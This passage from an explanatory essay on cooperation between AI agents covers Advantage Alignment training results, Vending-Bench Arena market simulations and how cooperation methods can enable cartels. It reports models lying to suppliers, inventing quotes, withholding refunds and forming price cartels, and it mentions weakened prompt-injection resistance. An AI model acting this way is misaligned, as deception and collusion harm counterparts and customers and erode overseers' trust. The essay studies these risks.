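| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

These figures bear on whether people would adopt such agents voluntarily. If a user's agent will meet an Advantage Alignment agent, the user does best to choose the same kind, which scores 41.6 compared with 30.0 for a greedy agent. Against a greedy agent, choosing Advantage Alignment lowers the score by only 1.3. If all other agents are one of these two kinds, Advantage Alignment is the better choice once about 10% of them use it. This is a large improvement on the agents with a combined objective in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which nobody had a reason to choose. The exact threshold is uncertain, however, because the 41.6 varied by 8.5 (one standard deviation) between training runs. The table also shows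 that greedy agents score highest in a population of agents that always cooperate.

Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as it could when playing with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate. So the method can improve the behavior of agents whose developers don't use it, as long as those agents learn from experience. But the user of a trusting agent would still be at a disadvantage. In a version of the game without messages, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 per round with partners that always cooperated, while those partners earned 103.

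The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behavior. All three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for it. All the language-model games had two players. During training, updating each agent requires the other's rewards, which rival companies are unlikely to share. A developer could instead train copies of its own model together, but this may not prepare an agent for partners with different habits.

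### Vending-Bench Arena

Training agents to resist exploitation can also make them more willing to exploit others. The clearest example comes from Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs a business for a simulated year and deals with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is its final balance, so a refund lowers the score unless it brings later sales. Futurism reports that in the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

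Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deceptive and power-seeking business practices. When Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, it left out the training it blamed for this behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 had "largely shed" the deceptive tactics but still formed cartels in 4 runs of the company's other business simulations. Anderson's claim that the behavior disappeared is therefore too strong.

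Removing the training may also have had a drawback. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that the model did somewhat worse in adversarial situations and at resisting prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The commentary gives the missing training as the likely reason. An agent that is less prone to cheat its rivals may therefore also be more vulnerable to them.

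Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but honesty may not be the reason. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning text, so its software compressed its memory more than twice as often. With less reasoning it earned more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects the difference came from remembering things for longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is better evidence that a model can succeed without lying. It made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, although it took part in price cartels.

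The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment because the two models differ in other ways. The part that Anthropic removed also combined business skills with defenses against hostile agents, so either could have caused the problem. The improvement also didn't last. Fable 5, released soon afterwards, lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In the Arena, it was the only model to propose price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the other simulations.

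Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 shows how a developer's own tests can miss misconduct in a competitive market. It calls Opus 5 the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behavior. The multi-agent tests it lists involve searching for information and writing programs, not competing for customers. In Andon Labs' market, however, Opus 5 invented suppliers' quotes and withheld refunds. TechRepublic adds that it also broke truces with its competitors, though this may have benefited the vending machine customers.

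### Cooperation against outsiders

Any method that helps agents cooperate can also help sellers form a cartel. Between two sellers, the contract at the start of this section becomes a fine for cutting prices, and Advantage Alignment teaches each seller to punish the other's price cuts. Researchers sometimes use "cooperate" and "collude" for the same behavior. Duque and colleagues cite a paper in which simple learning agents find a cooperative strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the word for this in the paper's title is "collude".

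This is a serious objection to cooperation as a goal in itself, but some outsiders benefit when agents cooperate. Piche and colleagues mention AI companies' web crawlers that competed to download code and accidentally took small hosting sites offline. An agreement to take turns would have helped the sites as well as the companies.

One reply to the objection is to give outsiders a say in the agreement. Suppose the two sellers get 3 each and their customers get 0 when prices are high, while competition gives the sellers 1 each and their customers 7. A contract between the sellers alone raises their total from 2 to 6. If the customers had an agent that could veto the contract, the sellers would have to offer them at least 7 to accept high prices. The sellers gain only 4 from high prices, so no cartel contract could win everyone's consent. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem still holds,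 but the total being maximized now includes the customers' payoff.

Training needs a similar correction. The Advantage Alignment formula includes only the two agents' advantages, so a developer would have to include the customers' losses in the agents' rewards. Carichon and colleagues cite this line of research when they warn that rewarding agents for collaboration could make them conform too readily or defer to dominant agents. Their standard of holistic alignment would count the customers, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

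Representing customers is difficult in practice because they are numerous and many don't know that the agents exist. If each had a veto, one person could block a useful agreement or demand a large payment to allow it, and it would be hard to tell who was bluffing because valuations are private. A regulator or consumer group could act for all of them, but its agent would need to be about as skilled as the sellers' agents.

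The representative must also be able to find out about the agreement. A regulator can inspect the terms and records of a written contract. The log that one seller uses to prove that the other cut its price can also serve as evidence to the regulator that they had agreed not to. Sellers trained to answer each price cut with another leave no such document, so a regulator would have to infer the cartel from their prices or test how the agents respond when one of them charges less.
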